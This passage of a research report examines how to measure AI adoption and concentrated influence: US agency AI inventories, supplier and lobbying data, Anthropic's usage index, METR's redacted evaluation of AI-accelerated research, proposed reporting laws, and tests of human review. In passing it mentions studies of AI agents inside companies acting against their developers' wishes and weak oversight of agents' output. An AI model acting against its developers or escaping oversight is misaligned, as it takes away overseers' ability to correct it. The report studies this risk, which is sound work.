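US agencies also have to publish inventories of their AI uses every year, and for 2025 they reported 3,611 uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the increase over 2024 at 105 percent, starting from a 2024 count of 1,757. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69 percent, which matches the larger 2024 count of about 2,133 in ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (2026).

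Even 69 percent overstates the growth in actual use. NASA's reported total rose from 18 to 425, more than a quarter of the whole increase, but the agency said this was mainly because it had changed what it reported, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA, the increase is about 51 percent.

The entries can also range from a laboratory experiment to a system that handles benefit claims for a whole country. According to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, agencies had fully deployed only 1,040 of the 3,611 uses and had already retired 314.

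The inventories are least informative about everyday office work. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office, lets agencies report 20 common uses collectively, including writing first drafts, summarising long reports and generating code. OSHRC, a small workplace-safety commission, answers yes or no for each of these uses in its *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025), names the product and gives a range for the number of licences, such as 1–100. Yet an OMB official told a conference that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had given at least 10,000 employees a major chatbot. Text detection usefully complements the inventories because drafting is one of the uses that agencies can report in a single line.

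The biggest gap in the inventories is defence, because the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to publish them. Other agencies can also leave out national security systems. According to IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* (2026), the Defense Department has 1,319 of the government's 1,743 AI contracts and 98.9 percent of their potential value, about $90.7 billion.

Auditors have found errors and gaps in federal agencies' inventories of their AI uses. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed 23 civilian agencies and recommended that 15 of them correct or complete their inventories. According to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* (2026), the Small Business Administration published no inventory for 2021 to 2024, and its first, in March 2026, listed seven uses.

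The agency's inspector general then found that the list omitted a pilot program for detecting fraud in pandemic loans, as Bracken (2026) reports in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*. Contract records from January already showed a $300,000 deal with the data company Palantir for a fraud-prevention pilot. Comparing inventories with contracts could reveal similar omissions.

Australia requires most central government bodies to publish a statement about how they use AI, but exempts defence and intelligence bodies. Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, found statements from 101 eligible bodies in November 2025 and none from another 72. Every statement described compliance with regulations, but only 41 percent defined AI.

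### High-impact uses and human review

US agencies labelled 445 of their AI uses as high-impact, meaning that AI output is the principal basis for a decision or action with serious consequences. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of these among its 367 uses. The Department of Health and Human Services reported only two among its 447, so the count probably depends a good deal on how each agency applies the label.

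The previous administration's test was broader, covering AI that "significantly influenced" an outcome as well as AI that controlled it. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found 32 that agencies had downgraded, including nine in law enforcement at the Justice Department. Agencies explained over half of these downgrades by saying the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision. They put another 110 uses in a new category for systems they presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not.

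A system can have considerable influence without passing the new test. Suppose a program's warning raises the chance that officials investigate a loan from 5 to 20 percent. Dahl's M is 0.15, a large effect across a million loans, but the agency could reasonably say that its investigators' judgment was the principal basis for each case. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier rules, told FedScoop that it is much easier to establish whether AI is part of a decision process. A rule based on whether AI is involved would be better for tracking influence, although it would also cover many trivial uses.

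Agencies must describe the safeguards for a high-impact use once the use is fully deployed. AI Analytics found that they reported an established fail-safe for 37 of the 445 uses and an established appeal process for 16. About 71 percent of the answers were blank. Some blanks are legitimate because the system wasn't yet in operation, but Brookings found that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information.

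Even complete answers would reveal little about human review. On OMB's form, agencies state whether operators have training and whether the system has a fail-safe, but not how often staff reject the AI's output or how long they spend on each case. In October 2026, an Agriculture Department technology official called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). An agency in that position could truthfully report that it trains its operators, even if they had no time to check the AI's output.

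### From contracts to supplier shares

The inventories have a field for suppliers, but agencies often leave it empty. Government Executive counted 102 uses that involve Microsoft's Copilot and 25 that involve Anthropic's Claude. These are counts of entries, so a Copilot licence for one office counts the same as one for an entire department.

Agencies named a supplier for only 115 of 445 high-impact uses, according to AI Analytics' *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it*. Some of those entries are placeholders such as "AI Service Provider" or "Law Enforcement Sensitive". The Japanese company NEC, which makes face-recognition software, appears in at least nine Homeland Security entries under five descriptions, so counting each description separately would make it look like several suppliers.

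Procurement records are in dollars, so an analyst could add up each supplier's AI contracts for a year and calculate an HHI from the totals. But a contract's potential value can be larger than the amount committed so far. Suppose company A has a firm order for $20 million and the government may later buy another $180 million of its services, while company B has a firm order for $80 million. A has 20 percent of the committed money but 71 percent of the potential value.

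The published calculations don't yet give a reliable HHI for the suppliers of government AI. The 98.9 percent for the Defense Department measures concentration among buyers. IBM reports that two industry categories receive 98 percent of federal AI spending, but those categories contain many companies. CSET's *Tracking Industry in Government Contracts* (2023), from a Georgetown University research centre, ranked suppliers. The leader, ECS Federal, had received more than $78 million since 2005, about 16 percent of the roughly $500 million in the dataset. ECS is an IT services company, so it did not necessarily make the AI it delivered.

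In Britain, *Fault Lines* (2026) reports that Microsoft has won public contracts worth more than £1 billion since 2018, nearly three times Palantir's total and far more than the rest of the market combined. If that means more than half of the market, Microsoft's share alone adds over 2,500 points to the HHI, well above the American threshold for high concentration. But Microsoft also sells office software and cloud storage, and the total doesn't show how much of the money paid for AI. The study's interviews are stronger evidence of dependence. Local officials complained that they had few alternatives and that suppliers were slow to add the features they needed.

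### What the contracts hide

Cloud contracts often bundle AI with other services. In its 2025 agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole US government, Google offered AI tools and cloud services together and priced the AI at $0.47 per agency (GSA, 2025). The invoice would look the same whether an agency spent millions on cloud storage because it wanted the AI or used the AI only because it came with the storage.

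Resellers and subcontractors hide which company developed a model, so an agency can appear to have several AI suppliers even if they all resell the same model. Brookings cites a Wall Street Journal report that the Defense Department used Claude, through a contract with Palantir, in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In a list of the department's main contractors, that use would appear under Palantir.

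Contract records don't show every agency that uses a supplier's AI, because some agencies get access through another agency. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, for example, uses NEC's face recognition through Customs and Border Protection and has no agreement of its own with NEC.

Near-zero prices make revenue shares almost meaningless. Anthropic charged $1 for Claude, according to GSA (2025), and xAI charged $0.42 per agency for Grok, according to GSA. An agency that bought both, along with Google's offer, would spend $1.89, and Anthropic would receive 53 percent of that even if every employee used Gemini. Spending at these prices also doesn't reflect the scale of adoption, since GSA says its AI agreements have expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees.

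The end of such offers could provide better evidence. In September 2026 GSA announced a new ChatGPT agreement under which agencies pay for what they use, with no minimum order. If agencies keep using a product when its price rises from almost nothing to the commercial rate, they either value it highly or can't easily stop using it. Spending should also reflect use more closely now. But agencies can buy ChatGPT directly, through resellers or in cloud marketplaces, so analysts will have to combine records from all three.

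A forced switch would test dependence even more directly. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Trump administration ordered agencies to stop using the company's software. An agency that could replace Claude within a week depended on it much less than one that had to suspend a service. Those delays and costs would be a better measure of dependence than the original contract prices, but agencies may not keep such records. GAO found that four agencies, including GSA and the Defense Department, weren't prepared to share lessons from their AI purchases because their policies didn't require them to collect any.

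### Lobbying and election spending

Suppliers can also try to influence the governments that buy from and regulate them. Zuckerman, in *AI's railroad to corruption*, compares today's AI companies with the American railway companies of the late nineteenth century, whose owners turned wealth into political power, partly through bribery. The essay cites an estimate that US spending on data centres will average 3.63 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, compared with 2.24 percent for the railways between 1870 and 1890. Companies with that much at stake have a strong motive to influence policy, but the comparison doesn't show whether they succeed.

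US companies must report what they spend on federal lobbying every quarter. OpenAI reported $1.76 million for 2024, almost seven times as much as for 2023. Meta reported about $24 million for 2024, but its lobbyists also worked on subjects such as privacy and child safety. Companies list the issues they lobbied on but not which side they took. They also don't divide their spending by issue, so nobody can calculate an exact total for AI.

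Election spending is often easier to trace to a policy goal. Leading the Future, a group that supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Such groups report donations and spending to the Federal Election Commission, but a donor can stay hidden by giving through a nonprofit that doesn't name its donors.

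A high success rate wouldn't prove that a group's money helped its candidates win. If the group backs 20 candidates and 18 win, it may have chosen 18 who were going to win anyway, much like the senator in Dahl's problem of the chameleon. In a 1994 study, the economist Steven Levitt reduced this problem by comparing US House elections in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. The candidates' personal strengths changed little between elections, which made the effect of spending easier to isolate. Levitt found that spending had very little effect on the result.

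That finding may not carry over to lobbying, where a few meetings could change a clause that voters never notice. A company might also spend a lot because it is losing, or little because legislators already fear what it might spend against them. A better indicator would come from comparing the text of bills before and after lobbying, or the votes of similar legislators when the industry targeted only some of them.

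### Courts and legislatures

OMB's inventories cover only executive agencies, although GSA's agreements offer the same chatbots to courts and Congress. Researchers therefore have to look for traces of AI in court filings, judgments and laws.

Atkinson and O'Bryan cite a 2026 paper by Shah and Levy, who found that the release of general-purpose language models measurably changed how often people represent themselves in US federal courts. This is closer to Dahl's idea of power than a count of AI-written pages is, because it concerns what people do. But it shows AI's effect on the people who bring cases, not on the judges who decide them. Epoch AI has also run informal checks for AI text in federal court opinions, but these don't show whether AI influenced the decisions. A judge can reach a decision alone and use AI to polish the wording, or ask a chatbot which side has the better argument and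 then write every word of the opinion.

The figures closest to lawmaking are those for the Federal Register and the State Council, both about 1 percent. Those documents include notices and administrative orders as well as binding rules, and the researchers selected only documents that mention AI. The figures are also a poor guide to parliaments, where legislators could use AI to write speeches, summarise evidence or propose amendments without leaving a trace in the final law.

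Legislative complexity, which Kulveit and colleagues proposed as an indicator, is easier to calculate than to interpret. One common measure is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which estimates the years of American schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

Pan and colleagues applied the Flesch-Kincaid grade formula to the Australian AI statements and found a median grade of 14.2, which is college level and almost the same as for the privacy policies of popular apps. A law with 25 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word would get the same grade. Splitting each sentence in two would lower the grade to 9.3 without changing anyone's obligations. AI could make that edit in seconds, so a legislature that relied heavily on AI might produce laws that look simpler.

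The length of a law can overstate how hard it is to understand, because AI makes it easy to write a thousand-page bill but also easy for a citizen to find the two pages that matter. Since the concern is whether people can understand and contest the law, researchers could ask a sample of people what a new law requires of them, with and without help from AI. If people increasingly needed AI to answer correctly, that would be evidence of dependence, regardless of the law's reading grade.

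## What do AI companies report about use, and what would proposed laws add?

AI companies publish figures on what people do with their models, but very little that would let outsiders compare one company's influence with another's. Most laws proposed in the United States would instead add information about jobs. Companies' own use of their best models is the hardest use for outsiders to see. In November 2026 an outside evaluator concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably because of AI, but Anthropic kept most of the best evidence out of the published version of the evaluation.

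### From private conversations to percentages

Usage reporting means publishing aggregate figures on who uses AI, for what, how much, and how autonomously the AI acts. The most detailed example is the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use the company's Claude models. Anthropic uses a model to read the conversations so that it can compile statistics without having its staff read them.

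For the March edition, Anthropic (2026) first sampled 1 million conversations from 5 to 12 February. They came from its consumer website (Claude.ai) and its API, which lets developers connect Claude to their own software.

According to the January edition (Anthropic, 2026), Claude then answers set questions about each anonymised transcript, such as whether the conversation was for work, coursework or personal use, how much autonomy the user gave Claude, and whether it succeeded. Claude also matches the conversation to a task in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of what people do in each occupation.

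The next step is to group similar conversations. Clio, a system Anthropic's researchers described in 2024, does this and has a model write a short description of each group without personal details. Finally, Anthropic drops or merges groups that are too small. If only three people in a country asked about a rare disease, a published count could help someone identify them.

Sampling error is small with this much data. In a million independently sampled conversations, a share of 24 percent has a margin of error of about a tenth of a percentage point. Misclassification matters more. If Claude assigned the right task 90 percent of the time and spread its mistakes evenly over thousands of other tasks, the ten most common tasks would appear to make up 24 percent of conversations when their true share was nearly 27 percent. A constant error rate would barely distort a trend, but a new model or a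 reworded question could make usage appear to change when it hadn't. Claude also grades its own success, and outsiders can't check its judgments against the transcripts.

A one-week sample can also be unrepresentative. For its June report, Anthropic switched to continuous sampling and found that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Personal conversations rose from about 35 percent of the total on weekdays to just under 50 percent at weekends. Comparing a holiday week with a working week could therefore make an ordinary calendar effect look like a trend.

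### Tasks, autonomy and geography

The ten most common tasks made up 24 percent of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 and 19 percent in February 2026. This figure is like CR4, but with tasks in place of firms. Some of the drop came from programmers who moved from the website to Claude Code, a coding agent that runs through the API. Such a move could produce the whole drop even if nobody used Claude for anything new. If 24 of every 100 conversations concern the top ten tasks and six of those 24 move elsewhere, the top ten tasks make up 18 of the remaining 94 conversations, or 19 percent.

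Student holidays in some countries also helped reduce coursework from 19 to 12 percent of conversations, while an influx of casual users helped raise personal use from 35 to 42 percent.

In the API, by contrast, the ten-task share rose from 28 percent in August 2025 to 33 percent in February. But Claude Code splits a programming job into many small requests, and the classifier labels each one separately. The API figures therefore depend partly on how the software divides its work, much as agents that resend old text inflate token counts on OpenRouter.

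Even a reliably measured fall in task concentration wouldn't show that influence was becoming less concentrated. If a company's product spread from programming into medicine, law and people's friendships, its ten most common tasks would make up a smaller share of its use, while the company gained influence over more parts of people's lives.

The main June report doesn't update the ten-task share. It classifies conversations by what Claude produced, most often explanations (17 percent), documents and reports (15 percent), and guidance (11 percent). Of personal conversations, 22 percent ended in recommendations. This figure is closer to measuring influence than a list of work tasks is, because a recommendation can change what someone decides. But it doesn't show how many people followed the advice or would have done the same thing anyway.

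Anthropic has two measures of how much people hand over to Claude. The older one is the automation share, the percentage of conversations in which the user gives an instruction and contributes little else. The other rates Claude's autonomy from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). The autonomy rating is the better measure of who makes the decisions. "Translate this document" counts as automation, although translation leaves little to decide, but it gets one of the lowest autonomy scores, while building an app gets one of the highest. The two measures moved in opposite directions in February, when conversations on Claude.ai became slightly less automated but users gave Claude slightly more autonomy.

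By that rating, people delegate more in Claude Code than in ordinary chat or Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. The average gap is 0.37 points, and about two-thirds of it arises because people delegate more of the work within the same kind of task. A typical chat that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds, while a typical Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt.

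Differences between models don't fully explain the gap, which was still 0.26 points when both products ran on Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-range model. The product itself may cause people to delegate more, or people who already wanted to delegate may be more likely to choose a coding agent. The index can't separate these explanations. If the product is a cause, a company could change how much judgment millions of users hand over just by redesigning its software.

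An average can also hide the cases that matter most. A rise of 0.37 could mean that 37 out of 100 users moved up one point, or that about nine went straight from 1 to 5. The second would be more worrying if those nine users ran hospitals. Publishing the percentage of conversations at each level, by type of task, would let readers tell these two possibilities apart.

Anthropic reports that in the third of work conversations linked to the best-paid occupations, people took 1.53 times as many turns as in the lowest-paid third, and Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn. Anthropic finds this somewhat reassuring because it suggests that people stay involved in the most valuable work. But some of the extra turns may be corrections of Claude's mistakes, and Anthropic infers the occupation from the task, so it doesn't know whether the user works in that occupation.

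Anthropic has started to survey its users. It linked about 9,700 survey responses to samples of the same people's sessions, and found that those who used Claude in the most automated way were the most optimistic about their pay and job prospects. They also reported learning as much as everyone else. Anthropic acknowledges that enthusiasts may simply delegate more, and that people can lose skills without noticing. Respondents were far from typical of the public, as about 30 percent worked in computing or mathematics and only 12 percent were women.

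Anthropic's January edition listed the United States, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and South Korea as the leading countries by total use. The March edition adjusted for working-age population and found that the top 20 countries' share of per-person use had risen from 45 to 48 percent. Use became more even within the United States, where the top five states' share of per-person use fell from 30 to 24 percent between August and February. However, Anthropic now expects states to take five to nine years to reach roughly equal use, up from its earlier estimate of two to five years.

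Per-person shares are easy to misread because each country counts equally, whatever its size. Suppose a country of 1 million people has two conversations per person, and one of 100 million has one per person. The small country has 67 percent of the per-person total but 2 percent of the conversations. The per-person share is useful for studying unequal access, but the share of conversations is more relevant to influence because it shows where most of the affected people live.

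### Why one company's figures can't describe the market

OpenAI and Microsoft have published comparable studies, but with different units of analysis. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) classified messages from consumer accounts and found that 73 percent were unrelated to work by June 2025. Anthropic classifies whole conversations. If someone sends 20 messages about a program in one chat and two about a recipe in another, programming makes up half of the conversations but 91 percent of the messages.

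Microsoft's *Working with AI* (2025) analyzed 200,000 conversations from 2024 with the company's Copilot chatbot, separating the task a person wanted to do from the task the AI performed. For instance, a person might be trying to fix a printer while the AI is teaching them how. This distinction helps in judging influence, because in such a case the AI gives advice and the person still acts. Microsoft has also estimated the share of each country's working-age population that uses AI, which was 28 percent for the United States in late 2025. That estimate covers AI products in general, so it measures adoption rather than any one supplier's reach.

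None of these studies can produce an HHI for the market, because each covers only one company's users, so that company's share of the data is always 100 percent. Even if one company's market share were known, the HHI could still vary widely. A company with 30 percent of the market contributes 30², or 900, points. If hundreds of tiny suppliers split the rest, they would add almost nothing, but a single rival with the other 70 percent would add 70², or 4,900. The HHI could therefore be anywhere from just over 900 to 5,800.

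Analysts looking for concentration in a particular kind of work would need each company's total use and its breakdown by task, with tasks defined the same way across companies. Suppose company A handles 100 million conversations, 1 percent of them about law, and company B handles 20 million, 20 percent of them about law. A has 83 percent of all conversations, but B has 80 percent of the legal ones. Analysts worried that one company's model might shape how people understand their legal rights would therefore need to watch B, even though A is larger overall.

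Business use is less visible. Anthropic's API figures cover only requests sent to it directly, so they leave out businesses that use Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon. Even for direct requests, Anthropic may not know who is affected. If a bank uses Claude to assess loan applications, the borrowers aren't counted as users because they have no Claude account. Some business contracts also prevent the supplier from keeping transcripts. Customers have good reasons to want such terms, but as a result, usage reports may cover requests for recipes better than decisions on credit or medical care.

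### What outsiders learned inside Anthropic

Companies' use of their own models doesn't appear in consumer or sales data. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) reported in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

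Hours are a rough measure because an agent can spend an hour on a trivial search or on a major design decision. The reading time is more informative about oversight. If reading everything would take 20 hours a week and an employee spends four, at least four-fifths of the output goes unread. Some of it may not need reading, and the employees had started building tools to monitor their agents instead.

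In Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company proposed three public measures, with a snapshot of its own figures:

- how much AI research and development AI itself performs
- how well people oversee the actions of AI agents
- how the company divides its computing power among different uses.

For now, though, a company can stop publishing such figures or change how it calculates them.

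Outside evaluators can check what a company reports. Between August and October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR reviewed staffing data, employee surveys, training compute and the performance of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

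METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. If the pace doubled, that means research would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. This is one of the few published estimates of Dahl's p₂ for AI, although it concerns research speed and not control over people.

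Adding internal data on unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration in progress from about 1.7 to 1.9 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The added data also made it hard to maintain that progress had jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and had otherwise continued at its old rate, which someone who saw only the released models could argue.

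Access also let METR disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

Readers can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The missing material included the analysis of what might slow research down. This gap is serious because METR's finding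 that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration is probably its most important one for the future. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

Redaction was a smaller problem in an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* said that, except where noted, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. That exercise studied the risk that AI agents inside the companies would act against their developers' wishes. Evidence about the pace of research is more commercially sensitive, since it could show competitors how to speed up.

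Anthropic gave this reason to a committee of the British Parliament that had asked for the full report. White (2026) refused the request on the company's behalf on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title, arguing that a good reason not to publish something is not a reason to keep it from a parliamentary committee, and asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

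There are two ways to handle such secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) proposes giving evaluators access like that of the company's own employees and having them publish their conclusions. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) for publishing more of the evidence itself. Cotra says that the science of losing control of AI is too young for evaluators to verify safety claims as accountants verify accounts, and that nobody can develop standards from opaque judgments. Cotra's argument seems right for a subject with no settled methods, but a trusted auditor's figure might be enough for simpler facts, such as how many computers a company reserves for its own research.

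### What the proposed laws would collect

In the United States, legislators have mostly asked for data on work:

| Proposal | Who would report | What | How often | Compulsory? | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce Transparency Act (S. 4476) | AI providers and their business, government or institutional customers | Use by task, place and adult age range, and changes over time | No fixed schedule | No | Introduced and sent to a Senate committee in April 2026 |
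| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (S. 3108) | Listed companies and federal agencies | Layoffs, hiring, unfilled jobs and retraining due to AI | Quarterly | Yes | Introduced in November 2025 |
| Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft | Certain companies and federal agencies | AI's effects on jobs, including layoffs | Quarterly | Yes | Discussion draft from March 2026 |

The first proposal, the U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), comes closest to usage reporting. It would let companies send aggregate data to the Labor Department, which would put combined figures in a public database. A company's first submission would cover the previous two years, and the data would have to be at least 91 days old. The department could seek a court order against a company that knowingly misrepresented its data.

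The bill would do little to reveal concentrated influence. The department could not attribute any published figure to a particular company, so nobody could calculate market shares from the database. Systems designed mainly for a company's own use would be exempt, which would exclude much of what METR studied. Companies could not submit anything their contracts protect, and the bill's definition of reportable data excludes whatever a provider "has contractually defined as confidential". A provider could therefore reduce what it has to report by changing its standard contract.

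The listed fields also don't include autonomy, so a lawyer who asks what a legal term means could look the same in the data as one who files an AI-written contract without reading it. The bill calls for the distribution of use across tasks but doesn't explicitly call for totals. Suppose one company has 1 billion conversations, 10 percent of them about law, and another has 10 million, half of them about law. Together, 10.4 percent of their conversations are about law, but a department that knew only the two percentages might average them and report 30 percent.

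Participation is voluntary, and agencies could not hold a refusal against a company, so the database could also miss the companies whose data matter most. If a supplier whose AI is used unusually heavily in schools or courts stayed out, as it might prefer to, the remaining figures would understate such use.

The two proposals would make quarterly reports compulsory, but the reports would reveal even less about which companies have influence. An employer might report that AI had led it to lay off 200 people, but not which model replaced them or who now controls the work. The figures could still be useful evidence about workers' bargaining power, which the labour share measures only roughly. But employers would have to decide whether AI caused a layoff, and they may not want to admit it. New York added a question about automation to its mass-layoff notices in March 2025, and Bloomberg reported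 almost a year later that no employer had answered yes.

Some existing rules require companies to report information that bears more directly on AI influence. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This is a rare legal duty that covers models before their public release. But the summaries are exempt from public-records requests, and the law doesn't require developers to report how much of their work AI performs.

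The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines to publish their average number of monthly users in the EU every six months. OpenAI reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, well above the 45 million at which the European Commission can impose stricter duties. A regulator could use these figures to compare the reach of different search services. But the figures don't show how often people use a service or how much they rely on it, and OpenAI's figure leaves out ChatGPT conversations that involve no search.

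The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computing power they used for training and to give this information to the EU's AI Office on request. Training is only one use of computing power, however, and the documents don't have to be public. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports on very large training runs and on who owned very large computing clusters. The ownership data could have been used to calculate an HHI for computing power without relying on cloud revenue. President Trump revoked the order behind the proposal in January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule.

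The possible fields differ a great deal in what they could show about influence:

| Field | What it would show | Closest existing or proposed source |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs lost or created because of AI | Workers' bargaining power, but not which supplier gained | The two quarterly proposals |
| Use by task and place | Where people use AI, but not whose | S. 4476 |
| Autonomy by task | How much judgment users hand over | Anthropic's index, for Claude only |
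| Users of each named service | Each supplier's reach | EU user counts, for platforms and search |
| Work and oversight of internal agents | How far AI companies rely on unchecked AI | Anthropic's proposed measures |
| Division of computing power | Capacity a company keeps for itself | Anthropic's proposed measures |

### Objections and other ways to get the data

Aggregate figures can expose individuals even when every published group is large. If a company reports that 105 people in a county asked about bankruptcy and that 104 of them lived outside one village, anyone can work out that one person in the village asked. Statistical agencies deal with this by withholding related figures or adding small random errors. These methods work well for broad categories but make figures for small towns less accurate.

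Government surveillance is a harder problem, because officials could misuse even figures that identify nobody. An immigration agency might send more officers to a city where questions about asylum had surged. S. 4476 gives broad examples of categories, such as writing, coding and research, but lets the Labor Department set and update the categories. A law could reduce the danger by banning use of the data for enforcement and listing subjects that no agency may count separately.

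The trade-secret objection is strongest for information that would help competitors, such as how a company trains its models, and weaker for last year's number of users. Current, detailed data could also help AI suppliers coordinate, much as rental records may have helped landlords. The 91-day delay in S. 4476 reduces this risk, though it is much shorter than the 12 months in RealPage's settlement.

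A statistical agency could collect each company's figures in confidence and publish only the HHI, but in a small market even that can reveal companies' shares. Suppose three suppliers have 50, 30 and 20 percent, for an HHI of 3,800. The largest knows its own share, so it can work out that the other two add up to 50 and their squares add up to 1,300, which is true only of 30 and 20. The agency could avoid this by publishing a range, such as "above 1,800", and letting approved researchers study the exact figures in a secure facility. Governments already give researchers access to confidential tax and business records this way.

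Cost seems a minor objection for large companies. If a conversation averages 5,000 tokens and a model costs $1 per million tokens, classifying a million conversations costs about $5,000. Lawyers and privacy engineers would cost far more, and a small start-up might struggle to pay them. A law requiring reports could therefore exempt companies below a certain size, which would hardly affect an HHI.

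People could also report their own use. Several chatbots let users download their conversations, which they could donate to researchers after removing private details. For the WildChat dataset, researchers offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their chats, and collected about a million conversations. Donors are unlikely to be typical users, and their chats may contain private information about other people. Employees usually can't donate conversations from work, because the employer owns them.

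Individual-level reports could nevertheless reveal how many people rely on one supplier, which no single company knows. Prat's attention shares measure this reliance for news. If two AI suppliers each handle half of all conversations, the HHI is 5,000 whether everyone uses both equally or each person uses only one. Distinguishing between these markets requires data that follow the same person across suppliers.

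## Can these figures separate influence from mere use, and give warning in time?

Supplier revenue, counts of AI-written pages and usage reports all tend to rise when people use more AI, whether that gives them more control over their lives or less. Researchers can tell which is happening through experiments and close observation, but so far only inside a single hospital, office or chatbot. Giving warning is harder still, because when a danger is rare, even a fairly accurate indicator would mostly raise false alarms. These figures are therefore better for choosing what to investigate than for proving that anyone has lost influence.

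### When more AI means more control

A short online post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, raises the objection with an example from programming. If everyone uses AI to write all their code, they haven't necessarily lost anything important, and many will be glad that it does so much of the work. AI's share of new code would be 100 percent whether programmers chose what to build and tested the result or shipped whatever the model wrote.

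A commenter on the post compares this with musical instruments. A piano lets people compose music they could never work out with their voice alone, so a pianist's dependence on the piano is hardly a loss of power. But more options alone don't make someone more powerful. Someone who could edit a sound wave directly could in theory produce any sound, but would probably find it harder to make music than a pianist does. The post's more extreme example is a remote control for the universe that comes with no explanation of its buttons. A formal measure that counted reachable outcomes would rate the remote's owner as extremely powerful, which seems wrong.

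The post therefore suggests adding other evidence to the adoption figures. Researchers could interview people who use AI in a particular job about how much control they feel they have, and test whether they can predict what the system will do and whether they really check its decisions.

A prediction test needs a fair baseline. Suppose a loan program approves 85 percent of applicants, and a loan officer correctly predicts 90 percent of its decisions. Always guessing "approve" would be right 85 percent of the time, so the officer has closed only a third of the gap between that guess and perfect prediction. If an update to the program left the officer doing no better than always guessing "approve", the officer would be less able to spot a strange decision, even though the bank used the program as much as before. However, people can predict a program's decisions without controlling them. For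 example, a tenant may know how much a landlord's software will raise the rent and still have to pay it.

Interviews can show why people rely on a system, but people don't always know how much they rely on it. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* reports a trial run of interview questions in which most participants did not fear that doctors would lose clinical autonomy. Experiments with radiologists give more reason to worry.

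### Do reviewers really check?

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent.

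This comes close to measuring power in Dahl's sense, because the researchers controlled the advice. But they compared right advice with wrong advice, rather than advice with no advice, so part of the gap may reflect how much the right advice helped. A real product that was wrong 30 percent of the time would probably also lose its users' trust.

Planting errors works outside medicine too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They objected to 44 percent of the planted errors and 10 percent of the correct ratings. They caught 55 percent of the errors that were off by four points, but only 29 percent of those off by two. Missing an error didn't necessarily mean being swayed by it. The experts revised their own ratings in 21 percent of cases with a planted error, not much more than the 17 percent where the AI was right.

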